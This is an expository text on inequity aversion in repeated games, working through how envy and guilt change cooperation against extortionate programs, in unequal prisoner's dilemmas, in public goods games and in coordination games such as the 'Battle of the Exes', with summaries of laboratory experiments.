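In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that are well suited to this purpose. An extortionate strategy cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the partner while taking most of the gains. More exactly, it keeps its own average surplus over the mutual-defection payoff P at χ times the partner's surplus, whatever the partner does:

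$$\pi_E - P = \chi\,(\pi_H - P)$$

Here the first payoff is the extortioner's average per round and the second is the human's. One extortioner with χ = 3 is designed for the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. It cooperates with probability 0.69 after mutual cooperation, with probability 0.54 after it defects and the human cooperates, and never after the human defects. If the human always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in about 64% of rounds. She then averages 1.91 points and the extortioner averages 3.73, so its surplus over 1 is 2.73, three times her 0.91. If she always defects, both get 1.

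A money-maximiser gives in, because 1.91 is more than 1. Now suppose the human compares average payoffs, and let h be her surplus over P. The program is ahead by (χ − 1)h, so her utility is

$$U_H = P + h - \alpha(\chi-1)h = P + h\,[\,1-\alpha(\chi-1)\,]$$

If the bracket is positive, she wants h to be as large as possible and always cooperates. If it is negative, the best she can do is to make h zero by always defecting. She therefore prefers mutual defection when

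$$\alpha > \frac{1}{\chi-1}$$

The cutoff for α is 0.5 at χ = 3 and 2 at χ = 1.5. Her guilt doesn't matter, because she never gets ahead of the program. At χ = 3, a player with α = 1.2 values full cooperation at about −0.27 and mutual defection at 1. Comparing payoffs round by round gives the same cutoff for the choice between always cooperating and always defecting, since neither puts her ahead in any round.

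This is the ultimatum game in another form. The human's share of the total surplus is 1/(1 + χ), or 25% at χ = 3, and a responder with α = 0.5 is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of 25%. The cutoff share is the same in both games for every α, so anyone who would refuse a given share in an ultimatum game should also refuse to cooperate with an extortioner who leaves her that share. However, she can see an ultimatum offer immediately, while the extortioner's share becomes clear only over many rounds.

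Experimenters compare extortion with a generous strategy that never does better than its partner. If a human always cooperates with the generous program, both get R. If she defects, both lose money. At the strength used in the experiments, the program loses three times as much as she does, so only a competitive person with a β below −0.5 would want to defect. She gains a similar amount of money by cooperating with either program, but an envious person has to choose between money and equality only against the extortionate one.

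### When people give in

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 German biology students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs. Two were extortionate, with χ = 3 and χ = 1.5, and two were generous. The students did not know that their partner was a program or how long the game would last.

Both extortioners earned more than the people they played, but less than the generous programs. The extortioners made 19 to 21 cents per round and the generous programs nearly 24 cents, because people cooperated in only 34% of rounds with an extortioner and in 68% with a generous program. The gap widened as the game went on. Cooperation with the extortioners rose only slightly, from 30% to 40%, and the rise could have been chance.

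Hilbe and colleagues estimate that cooperating 10 percentage points less often with the stronger extortioner cost a person 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents. A Fehr–Schmidt player who is behind would accept that loss if her α were above about 0.6, close to the theoretical cutoff of 0.5.

Fehr and Schmidt's original four types roughly imply how many people should always defect. At χ = 3, the 40% of people with an α of 1 or more should always defect, and the 30% with an α of exactly 0.5 should be indifferent. At χ = 1.5, only the 10% with an α of 4 should always defect. Weighted by the number of students in each treatment, this means between 26% and 42% of all students should always defect. A third of the students never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

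The model does much worse with the other two thirds. It predicts that they will always cooperate, but fewer than 14% of the students did so in the last ten rounds. The rest cooperated some of the time. They may still have been working out what the program was doing or responding to its last move. People were almost four times as likely to cooperate after the program had cooperated as after it had defected. A conditional cooperator would behave this way whether or not she kept track of anyone's total earnings.

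McAvoy and colleagues found a smaller difference in cooperation between the mild extortioner and the mildly generous program than between the stronger pair. Envy predicts this, because the cutoff for α is four times as high. Reciprocity also predicts it, because the milder extortioner defects less often.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) got the opposite result under different conditions. They used only the stronger pair of programs, with 256 students in China. Half of the students knew they were playing a computer program, and half knew only that they had a fixed opponent. Half played about 60 rounds and half about 500.

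| What subjects knew | Length | Which program earned more? | With which program did people cooperate more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent is a program | 500 rounds | Extortionate | No clear difference |
| Opponent is a program | 60 rounds | No clear difference | Generous |
| Not told | 500 rounds | Generous | Generous |
| Not told | 60 rounds | Generous | Generous |

Extortion did better only when people knew about the program and had plenty of time. In that case, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26. People cooperated with the extortioner in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner earned 3.13 points per round, more than steady mutual cooperation would have earned it.

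The long games show that a lack of time can't be the whole explanation. If people in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment were merely slow to find the most profitable reply, playing 500 rounds should have helped them find it, whatever they believed about the opponent. But when Wang and colleagues ran games that long without telling people that the opponent was a program, cooperation with the extortioner fell as the game went on. People seem to have cooperated less because they learned from experience that they were being treated unfairly.

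In the 60-round games, people cooperated less with the extortioner even when they knew it was a program. They may have needed more time to learn how a randomising program responds, and the extortioner's frequent defections discourage people from trying to cooperate. The results of the two studies are therefore consistent. People refuse extortion partly because they haven't yet learned that giving in earns them more, and partly because they object to being exploited by what they take to be a person.

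Subjects may refuse to cooperate out of envy or to make the other person share, and telling them that the opponent is a program weakens both motives. To separate the two, experimenters could tell subjects that the opponent is a fixed program whose earnings go to another student. Envious subjects would then still refuse to cooperate, while those holding out for a better deal would give in.

### Holding out for a fair share

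If the extortioner can change its strategy, a player who refuses to cooperate may earn more in the long run. Suppose an extortioner learns that a player accepts any χ up to 1 + 1/α and refuses anything higher. Its best choice is then to set χ at that limit. Against a player with α = 1.2, it would lower χ from 3 to about 1.8, and her share of the surplus would rise from 25% to 35%. Envy raises her earnings here for the same reason as in the ultimatum game, provided the other player can find out how much she will tolerate.

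Theorists have studied players who insist on fairness without assuming that these players feel envy. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) describes several classes of "unbending" strategies. An extortioner facing an unbending player earns less when it demands a larger advantage. A partner that adapts to maximise its own payoff therefore moves towards fairness, without the unbending player having to change its own strategy.

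*Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) gives an example with the same payoffs as the human experiments. One unbending strategy, found by a machine-learning search, makes χ = 1 the extortioner's best choice, so the two players split the surplus equally. In simulated populations where players interact with their neighbours, unbending players limit the damage from extortion and help cooperation survive.

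These results about programs show that refusing extortion can be profitable, though not that people refuse it for the sake of later gains. The refusals in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment are therefore not clear proof of envy. The students lost money because the program couldn't adapt, which they had no way of knowing.

Human partners can adapt. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people playing a repeated social dilemma do try to extort their partners, cooperating less in order to earn more than them. They succeeded only where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other settings, their attempts caused cooperation to break down, which left both sides worse off.

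## Repeated experiments where cooperation pays one player more

When cooperation pays both players equally, envy does not affect the critical discount factor. It can only make a player wary of starting to cooperate, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary caution. Unequal gains give a clearer test of envy, because one player earns less than the other whenever both cooperate.

### How envy enters the critical discount factor

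Bland and colleagues changed one number in the running example. If both players cooperate, Ann earns 9 points instead of 6, while Bob still earns 6. Each cell lists Ann's points first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 9, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Ann defects | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

Mutual cooperation leaves Bob 3 points behind, so it is worth 6 − 3α to him in each round. Exploiting Ann is worth 10 − 10β once, and mutual defection is worth 3 in every later round. If both use grim trigger, he keeps cooperating when

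$$\frac{6-3\alpha}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 10 - 10\beta + \frac{3\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta \;\geq\; \frac{4+3\alpha-10\beta}{7-10\beta}$$

for β below 0.7. Without envy, this is the same threshold as with equal gains of 6. With α = 1.2 and β = 0.5 it comes to 1.3, which no discount factor can reach. Mutual cooperation is then worth only 2.4 to Bob and mutual defection is worth 3, so he would turn down the cooperative relationship even if it lasted for ever. The same is true at any α above 1.

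Ann needs little patience to cooperate. Her critical discount factor is 0.14 if she cares only about money, and zero once her β is above 1/7.

The predicted effect of envy depends on which estimate of α we use. The table compares the equal game, where both players earn 6, with Bob's position in the unequal game.

| Source of α and β | Critical δ, equal | Critical δ, Bob | Risk-dominance threshold, equal | Risk-dominance threshold, Bob |
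|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money-maximiser (0, 0) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Values used by Bland and colleagues (1.2, 0.5) | 0 | none | 0.82 | none |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, games only (0.63, 0.11) | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, weighted means (0.47, 0.33) | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, individual choices only (0.12, 0.31) | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Unequal gains should reduce cooperation sharply if people are as envious as they appear in ultimatum games, but the reduction should be hard to detect if they are only as envious as they appear when they alone choose between payments.

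### What people did

Bland and colleagues recruited 770 students at Purdue University and the University of Valencia, 110 for each of seven treatments. Six treatments combined three games with two continuation probabilities, 0.1 and 0.8. The games were the running example, the unequal game above, and a game in which mutual cooperation gives both players 9 points. Players in these six treatments kept the same role throughout. In the seventh, players swapped roles after every round of the unequal game, with δ = 0.8.

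Everybody first played the ultimatum game and the list version of the dictator game that Blanco and colleagues had used, which measured each person's α and β. They then played ten repeated games with partners drawn from a group of ten. After each round, the experimenter rolled a 20-sided die in front of them to decide whether the game went on. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round.

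| Points from mutual cooperation | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 each | 11% | 34% |
| 9 and 6, fixed roles | 12% | 32% |
| 9 and 6, alternating roles | – | 50% |
| 9 each | 40% | 70% |

People cooperated about as often when the gains were unequal as when both earned 6, and a higher δ raised cooperation by about the same amount in both games. Yet these subjects looked very envious in the ultimatum game. Their median α was 1.50 and their median β was 0.53. Mutual cooperation in Bob's role is worth 1.5 a round to someone with those values, so about half the people in that role should have refused to cooperate at any δ.

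At δ = 0.8, the treatments rank as we would expect if players maximised their own money. For such players, the critical discount factor is 0.14 when both earn 9, 0.44 with alternating roles and 0.57 in the other two games.

Measured guilt predicted who cooperated. Going from a β of 0 to 1 raised the probability of cooperating in the first round by an estimated 9 to 16 percentage points, and the effect was statistically significant in three of four regressions. The estimated effect of α was practically zero in all four, and Bland and colleagues found no significant effect when they looked only at players in Bob's role.

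They also estimated which strategies people used in the last five games at δ = 0.8.

| Strategy | Both earn 9 | Unequal, Ann's role | Unequal, Bob's role | Both earn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 23% | 4% | 0% | 14% |
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 24% | 15% | 20% | 9% |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 9% | 29% | 14% | 22% |
| Always defect | 12% | 43% | 54% | 42% |

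In Bob's role, 54% of players always defected, compared with 42% in the equal game. We would expect envy to produce a difference in this direction, but this one is well within the margin of error.

The behaviour of players in Ann's role is harder to explain. A money-maximiser in that role has the same incentives as when both earn 9, and at δ = 0.8 she should cooperate if she is at least about 12% sure that her partner will play grim trigger. Roughly 32% of players in Bob's role started by cooperating, so she should usually have tried cooperating too. Only 28% of players in Ann's role did, compared with 79% when both earned 9. A model of money-maximisers matches the overall cooperation rate only if we assume that the player who gains less determines the rate for both. Perhaps players in Ann's role expected their partners to resent the unequal payoffs. Asking players what they expect their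 partners to do would be a simple way to find out.

### How far the result counts against envy

We can infer little about guilt from this result, because a higher β lowers the critical discount factor in all of these games. The treatments can therefore keep the ranking implied by monetary payoffs even if most people feel guilty about betrayal. The averages do offer slight evidence of guilt. When both players earn 9, money-maximisers can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 0.14, but 40% of people cooperated at δ = 0.1. A β of just 0.04 for both players would be enough to make cooperation an equilibrium at that δ.

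The averages do not rule out an effect of envy. At δ = 0.8, unequal gains lowered cooperation by an estimated 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 7, so the data are compatible with a fall of up to about 15 points. If the more envious half of the players in Bob's role all defected and nobody else changed their behaviour, cooperation would drop from 34% to about 25%, which is within that range. The stronger evidence against an effect is that people with a high α cooperated as often as people with a low one.

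Bland and colleagues suggest that the α measured in the ultimatum game partly reflects reciprocity. In the unequal game, the experimenters chose the payoffs, so Ann has done nothing to deserve punishment. This explanation fits the gap that Nunnari and Pozzi found between estimates from games and estimates from individual choices. With the estimates from individual choices, Bob's risk-dominance threshold is 0.67, compared with 0.63 when gains are equal, and both are below 0.8. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against carrying over an α of 1.2 or 1.5 from the ultimatum game, but much weaker evidence against a mild dislike of being behind. Bland and colleagues propose letting the favoured player pick the payoffs, to test whether inequality is harder to accept when that player chose it.

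The alternating treatment tests less than it seems to. People cooperated more in it than in the equal game, whereas a pair with α = 1.2 and β = 0.5 should cooperate less if players compare payoffs round by round. But players who compare totals should also cooperate more, since alternating roles nearly equalises the totals. An example is such a player at δ = 0.8 who thinks her partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect.

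| Game | Comparison | Value of grim trigger | Value of always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both earn 6 | either | 15 | 16 |
| Alternating roles, starting in Bob's position | round by round | 11.7 | 16 |
| Alternating roles, starting in Bob's position | totals | 17.3 | 16 |

The 50% cooperation rate is therefore what we would expect of both money-maximisers and inequity-averse players who compare totals. However, comparing totals doesn't help envy explain the results of the game with fixed roles. Bob falls further behind with every cooperative round, so his utility is the same whether he compares totals or single rounds.

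### Bad luck and running totals

In another experiment, people did respond to an inequality that nobody had chosen. Camera, Deck and Porter (2019), in *Do Economic Inequalities Affect Long-Run Cooperation & Prosperity?*, had 256 people play in groups of four. Each round, the computer formed new pairs and randomly made one member of each pair the donor and the other the recipient. If the donor gave, she earned nothing and the recipient earned 25 points. If she didn't, she earned 6 and the recipient earned 4.

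A donor loses 6 points by giving. Each player averages 12.5 points a round if everybody always gives, and 5 if nobody does. Giving can therefore be an equilibrium when 7.5δ/(1 − δ) is at least 6, or equivalently when δ is at least 4/9. The games lasted at least 15 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75. Even with full cooperation, some players got ahead by luck because they were recipients more often than others. Past luck doesn't affect what anyone can earn later, so it should be ignored both by players who maximise money and by those who compare payoffs round by round.

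Donors who had been unlucky, meaning recipients less than half the time, were about 6 to 9 percentage points less likely to give, even when they couldn't see how lucky the others had been. This could reflect reciprocity, since they had received fewer gifts to repay. When donors could see how often each player had been a recipient, unlucky donors were least willing to give to lucky recipients, which looks more like they were comparing themselves with the recipient. The evidence for this pattern was weak when donors saw only past roles (p = 0.10) and strong when they also saw earnings.

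| What donors saw about each player | Gifts given | Groups that always gave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 10 of 80 |
| Past roles | 48% | 2 of 80 |
| Past earnings | 50% | 4 of 80 |
| Past roles and earnings | 51% | 1 of 80 |

The fall from 57% to 48% is only marginally significant, and the other two falls in the share of gifts could be due to chance. The difference is clearer among donors who had not yet seen anyone refuse, who gave 78% of the time when roles were hidden and 55% when roles were visible. Once somebody refused, giving fell and stayed lower in every treatment, so a few refusals by unlucky donors could greatly reduce giving.

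These results are consistent with those of Bland and colleagues if most people are only mildly envious. Bob can avoid falling behind only by halving his own earnings, from 6 points a round to 3, which is worthwhile only if his α is above 1. An unlucky donor who refuses to give gains 6 points immediately and deprives the recipient of 21. She loses points later if the others stop giving, but a slight dislike of being behind could easily lead an undecided donor to refuse.

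### Inequality and the norm of cooperation

Inequality may also change what people think others will or should do. Teyssier and Wieczorek (2023), in *Inequality, social norms and cooperation*, recruited 500 Americans online and put them in groups of 50. Members met a new anonymous partner in every round, and the game continued with probability 0.95. Each person had an endowment of either 10 or 20, and could keep it (defect) or invest it in a joint project (cooperate). In groups that mixed the two endowments, the researchers divided the project's proceeds in one of two ways. The table shows what an unequal pair earned, with the richer player first.

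| Division of the proceeds | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 24, 24 | 20, 10 |
| Proportional to endowments | 32, 16 | 20, 10 |

Envy should make the poorer player more willing to cooperate under the equal division, because cooperation removes the inequality. It should make her less willing under the proportional division, where cooperation widens the gap from 10 to 16. Mutual cooperation is then worth 16 − 16α to her and mutual defection is worth 10 − 10α, so, like Bob, she prefers mutual defection if her α is above 1.

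The two divisions had almost the same effect. When group members had equal endowments, 11% chose to always defect and 51% to always cooperate. In both kinds of unequal group, 24% chose to always defect and 33–34% to always cooperate. Rich and poor players reacted alike. This pattern is hard to explain by envy or guilt over payoffs. Monetary incentives can't explain it either, because the proportional division leaves every critical discount factor unchanged.

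Beliefs explain part of the difference in cooperation. In the equal groups, 78% of people thought that participants should cooperate, compared with 63% under the equal division and 58% under the proportional one. People who held this view, or who expected more of the others to cooperate, were more likely to cooperate themselves.

These results only partly conflict with those of Bland and colleagues. In the first round, cooperation fell from 74% to 67% and 65%, and neither fall was statistically significant. The difference appears in the long-run strategies, which participants picked from a menu in a session of about five minutes, without playing any rounds. Bland and colleagues' subjects played ten repeated games and saw how their partners behaved. A norm may matter more to people who have no experience of the game, and more in a group of 50 strangers than in a pair.

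### Groups with rich and poor members

Most experiments on inequality and cooperation use a common fund with a known or limited number of rounds, and let members contribute any share of their endowment. Suchon and Théroude (2025), in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*, pooled individual decisions from 24 such experiments with 7,650 participants. Groups with equal endowments contributed 58.6% of their endowments, compared with 45.6% for groups with unequal endowments. In the unequal groups, the rich contributed 43.2% of their endowments and the poor 55.3%.

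The difference between poor and rich players' contributions grew with inequality. In Suchon and Théroude's model, contributions are 56% for the poor and 53% for the rich at a Gini coefficient of 0.06, where the group is nearly equal, and 51% and 31% at 0.45. In *Inequality, institutions and cooperation*, Markussen, Sharma and colleagues also found among more than 1,300 people in rural Vietnam that better-endowed participants contributed a significantly smaller share.

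Fehr–Schmidt preferences predict that the rich will contribute the larger share. Suppose each token in the fund returns half a token to every member. A member who is richer than all the others loses half a token by contributing one, but her lead over each of them shrinks by a token, so she gains if β, her aversion to being ahead, is above 0.5. A poor member who contributes falls a token further behind everyone who doesn't.

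Rich members still contribute more tokens than poor ones. If a rich member has 30 tokens and a poor one has 10, the average shares imply contributions of about 13 and 5.5, which narrow the gap between the two members from 20 to about 12.6. The rich reduce inequality, but by much less than people with strong guilt would.

Suchon and Théroude propose a different motive, a wish to contribute the same share as everybody else. If a member expects the others to contribute a share ŝ, her own best share is

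$$s^* = \hat{s} - \frac{(1-m)\,e}{2c}$$

where e is her endowment, m is what each token in the fund returns to her, and c is the strength of her wish to conform. With ŝ = 0.6, m = 0.5 and c = 25, someone with 10 tokens contributes 50% and someone with 30 contributes 30%, because each percentage point costs the richer person three times as much. But this model implies that the gap should widen with inequality from the first round, and in the data it didn't. People apparently had to see how the others behaved first.

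Another possible explanation is that the rich lose less money from a breakdown in cooperation when the group is more unequal. If everybody contributes everything, all members end up with the same amount, so those who started with more gain less. In a group with endowments of 30, 30, 10 and 10, and a return of 0.46 per token (the average in these experiments), full cooperation gives everyone 36.8, a gain of 6.8 for the rich and 26.8 for the poor. If the endowments are 35, 35, 5 and 5, the rich gain only 1.8.

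In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) varied how productive each player's contributions were. In some treatments, pairs of students with endowments of 36 and 12 played for at least 20 rounds without knowing exactly when the game would end. Players always earned equal payoffs if both contributed fully, so a dislike of inequality is a reason to contribute fully in all three cases below.

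| Whose contributions are worth more? | Richer player's gain from full cooperation | Poorer player's gain | Rounds in which both gave everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The richer player's | 6 | 30 | 43.5% |
| Neither's | 2.4 | 26.4 | 26.1% |
| The poorer player's | −1.2 | 22.8 | 18.3% |

Pairs cooperated more when the richer player gained more from cooperation. When her contributions were the more productive, the pair contributed about 70% of their endowments, as much as pairs with equal endowments and equal productivity. In this common-fund experiment, as in Bland and colleagues' unequal prisoner's dilemma, cooperation depended on how much money it could earn the player who gained least from it. That player started ahead in the common fund and ended up behind in the prisoner's dilemma.

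Wang, Hilbe and Zhang also found that players responded strongly to what their partner contributed in the previous round. A model with fairness preferences but no reciprocity could not explain how much players contributed. The best-fitting model combined reciprocity with a preference for contributing equal shares of the endowments.

Some experiments vary how much members get out of the fund instead of how much they start with. Bland and colleagues cite three finitely repeated experiments, including one by Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), as evidence that cooperation can be lower when it leads to unequal payoffs. They point out that the disadvantaged players in such experiments also have less money to gain by cooperating, so lower contributions needn't reflect a dislike of inequality. Their design avoids this by keeping Bob's earnings the same.

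*Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations* (Reuben and Riedl, 2013) shows that the outcome also depends on whether group members can punish each other. Without punishment, contributions in both equal and unequal groups fell towards zero, the amount money-maximising players would contribute in a game with a known last round. With punishment, contributions rose, and lasting differences in contributions emerged between groups and between types of member. According to the 2009 working paper, members used punishment to enforce these differences, which followed ideas of equity. People with no stake in the game disagreed about what a fair contribution was, some favouring equality and others equity or the largest total.

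Disagreement about what is fair matters more when a group must settle on one of several workable arrangements. In a second game, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang paid a fixed reward if contributions reached a threshold and nothing if they fell short. Unequal endowments made pairs miss the threshold more often, regardless of which player was more productive, and these pairs did particularly badly in the first few rounds. Reciprocity helps little in this game because when one player contributes more, her partner has a reason to contribute less. The richer player may think it fair for both to give the same number of tokens, while the poorer one prefers that both give the same share of their endowment.

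## Coordination and turn-taking when interests conflict

In Wang, Hilbe and Zhang's experiment, the players in pairs that missed the threshold wanted the reward but disagreed about who should pay for it. Many games similarly have several equilibria that favour different players, and everybody loses if the players can't settle on one.

### Two coffee shops

*The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments* (Hawkins and Goldstone, 2016) describes such a game, called the "Battle of the Exes". Ann and Bob have separated but still take their coffee breaks at the same time. Their town has two coffee shops, one better than the other, and neither enjoys the break if they meet. In *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), whoever has the better shop to themselves earns 3 points and the other earns 2, but both earn nothing if they choose the same shop.

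A single round has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. Ann gets the better shop in one, and Bob gets it in the other. If they play repeatedly, they can also take turns. The table shows what each arrangement is worth per round, ignoring discounting, when both players have α = 1.2 and β = 0.5.

| Arrangement | Average points (Ann, Bob) | Utility, comparing round by round | Utility, comparing totals |
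|---|---|---|---|
| Ann always gets the better shop | 3, 2 | 2.5, 0.8 | 2.5, 0.8 |
| They take turns | 2.5, 2.5 | 1.65, 1.65 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| They always collide | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both players would accept either arrangement rather than collide for ever. If they compare payoffs round by round, Ann wants to keep the better shop and Bob wants to take turns. More guilt would not change Ann's mind, because taking turns only replaces some of the rounds in which she is ahead with rounds in which she is behind. If they compare total payoffs, Bob still prefers taking turns and Ann is indifferent. She would prefer taking turns too if her β were above 0.5, whatever the two shops pay, so players who compare totals and feel enough guilt both prefer to take turns.

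Envy makes it harder to reach any agreement. Suppose Ann has the better shop and Bob starts going there too, hoping that she will give way. If he cares only about money, he loses 2 points in each collision and gains 1 point per round once she gives way. With α = 1.2 and β = 0.5, he loses only 0.8 in each collision and gains 1.7 per round once she gives way. Ann has the same reasons to hold out if Bob has the better shop. In the single-round equilibrium where both randomise, money-maximisers collide 52% of the time and these inequity-averse players collide 63% of the time.

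In a single round, Bob would rather collide than take the worse shop if his α is above 2. In general, the cutoff is the lower payoff divided by the gap between the two payoffs. If the shops pay 4 and 1 instead of 3 and 2, the cutoff falls to 1/3.

### How people share the better option

Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 568 people online and had pairs play a game for money. Each player steered a figure on a screen towards one of two targets. One target paid 1 cent, and the other paid 2 cents for some pairs and 4 cents for others. Some pairs had to commit to a target at the start of each round, while others could see each other moving and change course. Pairs played 60 rounds if the higher payoff was 2 cents and 50 if it was 4 cents.

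| Payoffs and timing | Share of possible money earned | Fairness | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 cents, committed in advance | about 70% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 1 or 2 cents, free to change course | 84% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 1 or 4 cents, committed in advance | about 70% | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 1 or 4 cents, free to change course | 84% | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Fairness is the number of rounds in which the less successful player got the higher payoff, divided by the number in which the other player did. Unpredictability measures how hard it is to guess what a pair will do next from what it has just done, so it is low for pairs that follow a fixed pattern. Two such patterns are taking turns and each player always going to the same side of the screen. The second is also fair in the long run because the computer placed the better target at random.

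Seeing each other move helped pairs avoid collisions. When the difference in payoffs was large, these pairs fought longer over the better target in the early rounds, but later fought less than pairs with a small difference. Hawkins and Goldstone conclude that high stakes push people to establish a convention, whereas with low stakes they can sort out each round individually.

The pairs in this experiment avoided collisions most of the time, which is hard to explain if players felt strong envy in each separate round. With payoffs of 4 and 1, a player with an α above 1/3 would rather collide than accept the 1-cent target, unless she expected something in return later. The median subject in Blanco and colleagues' experiment had an α of 0.61, so the players here were either less envious than that or looking beyond the single round. However, the experiment did not measure envy or guilt, and money-maximisers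 also have a reason to stop fighting over 4 cents.

Adding an equal but less profitable option gives a sharper test of how people compare payoffs. In *Compromise or Alternation?* (2026), partners played 20 rounds in which they earned points only if they chose the same option. Two options each split 300 points unequally, into 250 and 50, 220 and 80, or 180 and 120, depending on the treatment. A third option, the compromise, paid each partner 100.

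Taking turns gives each player an average of 150 points, so players who compare total payoffs should always prefer it to the compromise. Players who compare payoffs round by round should prefer it only if α + β is below 0.5 in the most unequal treatment, 0.71 in the middle one and 1.67 in the least unequal. With α = 1.2 and β = 0.5, they would choose the compromise in all three.

In the experiment, taking turns was the most common strategy in every treatment, which suggests that most people either compared total payoffs or disliked inequality only mildly. More pairs settled on the compromise when the payoffs were more unequal, as we would expect if some people compared payoffs round by round. Caution could also explain this, because in the most unequal treatment the player who lets her partner go first gets only 50 points and may doubt that her turn will come.

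### Equal totals without taking turns

A fairness score based on totals can't show whether players take turns. If Ann gets the better shop for 500 rounds and Bob gets it for the next 500, Hawkins and Goldstone's fairness measure gives a perfect score of 1. Players who compare only final totals would be satisfied. But Bob is 500 points behind halfway through, so a player who compares running totals would suffer throughout.

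Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore score the order of wins. In a game with n players, their main measure is calculated over every run of n consecutive rounds. A run scores 1 if a different player wins each round, and less if players win repeatedly or arrive together. With two players, a run scores 1 if each wins once and 0.25 if the same player wins twice. Ann and Bob's two long blocks therefore score about 0.25 overall.

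The measure was tested on selfish learning agents in a related game where only one agent can win the full prize. If several agents reach it together, each gets a small share, and if all of them do, nobody gets anything. The table gives the results for agents that could remember who won the previous round.

| Number of agents | Turn-taking score after learning | Score of agents that move at random |
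|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The agents took turns less than they would have by chance, yet their results on the usual measures were excellent. With five agents, the lowest earner's total was 96% of the highest earner's. Such ratios ignore the order of wins and everyone between the two extremes. Papadopoulos and colleagues also leave out agents with no wins or earnings, because one such agent would reduce the ratios to zero. The ratios can therefore be high even when some agents never win. On the turn-taking score, the group of ten did about as well as a group in which two agents alternate and the other eight never win.

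The researchers attribute the failure partly to the delay between letting another agent win and getting a turn in return. They tested only one simple learning method with one group of settings, so other learners may do better. Their agents also did not compare payoffs with each other. Hughes and colleagues found that guilt and envy can give learning agents an early signal about delayed effects. The same preferences might help here, provided the agents compare running totals of their payoffs.

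### When one side is stronger

Taking turns is difficult for people who meet a different partner in every round. They need another way to decide who yields, and a difference between the two sides can provide one.

Bigoni, Blazquez De Paz and Le Coq (2024), in *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, studied an extended Hawk–Dove game in which each player chooses how aggressive to be on an 11-point scale. The more aggressive player gets the larger share, but if both are as aggressive as possible, almost nothing is left to share. In every equilibrium where neither player randomises, one player yields completely, the other is aggressive, and they earn 100 points in total.

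In the experiment, each player had a strength, which determined how many points she earned by winning and how many were left for the loser. In the symmetric game, both players had a strength of 7.6, and the aggressive player earned 76 points while the other earned 24. In the asymmetric game, the strengths were 8.7 and 6.5. The stronger player earned 87 points when she was the aggressive one, leaving 13 for the weaker player, and the weaker player earned 65 when he was, leaving 35 for the stronger player.

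Inequity aversion favours the outcome with 65 and 35. The table shows how envious a player can be and still prefer to yield rather than fight when the opponent is as aggressive as possible.

| Who is aggressive? | Points (aggressive player, yielding player) | Highest α at which the other player yields |
|---|---|---|
| Either player, equal strengths | 76, 24 | 0.37 |
| The weaker player | 65, 35 | about 1 |
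| The stronger player | 87, 13 | 0.13 |

Someone with α = 0.5 would fight in the symmetric game. In the asymmetric game, she would yield only if she were the stronger player. Making the players unequal therefore creates an equilibrium that moderately envious people can accept.

Bigoni and colleagues had 432 people play five series of 15 rounds, in groups of eight with changing partners. By the end, people reached one of these equilibria an estimated 45.8% of the time in the asymmetric game and 24.2% in the symmetric one. The stronger side yielded more in 96.7% of cases. Earnings also ended up more equal, with an estimated Gini coefficient of 0.32 against 0.39.

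Inequity aversion is only part of the researchers' explanation. A stronger player who yields is sure of at least 35 points, compared with 24 in the symmetric game, so yielding is a better safe choice for her. A weaker player who yields may get only 13, so he risks less by fighting. For these reasons, players who care only about their own money but worry about what their opponent will do could settle on the same equilibrium, and an earlier theoretical analysis cited by Bigoni and colleagues predicts they will.

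Two other results suggest that inequity aversion had a limited effect. In a third treatment, equally strong players who fought earned 15 points each instead of 5. This lowers the cutoff for α from 0.37 to 0.17, so more people should have refused to yield, but the rate of coordination stayed the same, at 24.5%. Guilt should also have supported mutual yielding in the symmetric game, where it gives both players 50 points and a player with a β of at least 0.5 does not want to exploit a yielding opponent. About a quarter to a third of people started by yielding completely, and most of them expected their opponent to be fairly yielding too, but mutual yielding remained rare.

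### Expecting others to be envious

People may also avoid an unequal equilibrium because they expect others to object to it. Chmura, Kube and colleagues (2005), in *Testing (beliefs about) social preferences*, had pairs choose once between two options. If both chose the equal option, each got 225 points. If both chose the unequal one, player 2 got 250 and player 1 usually got more. If their choices differed, both got nothing from the game.

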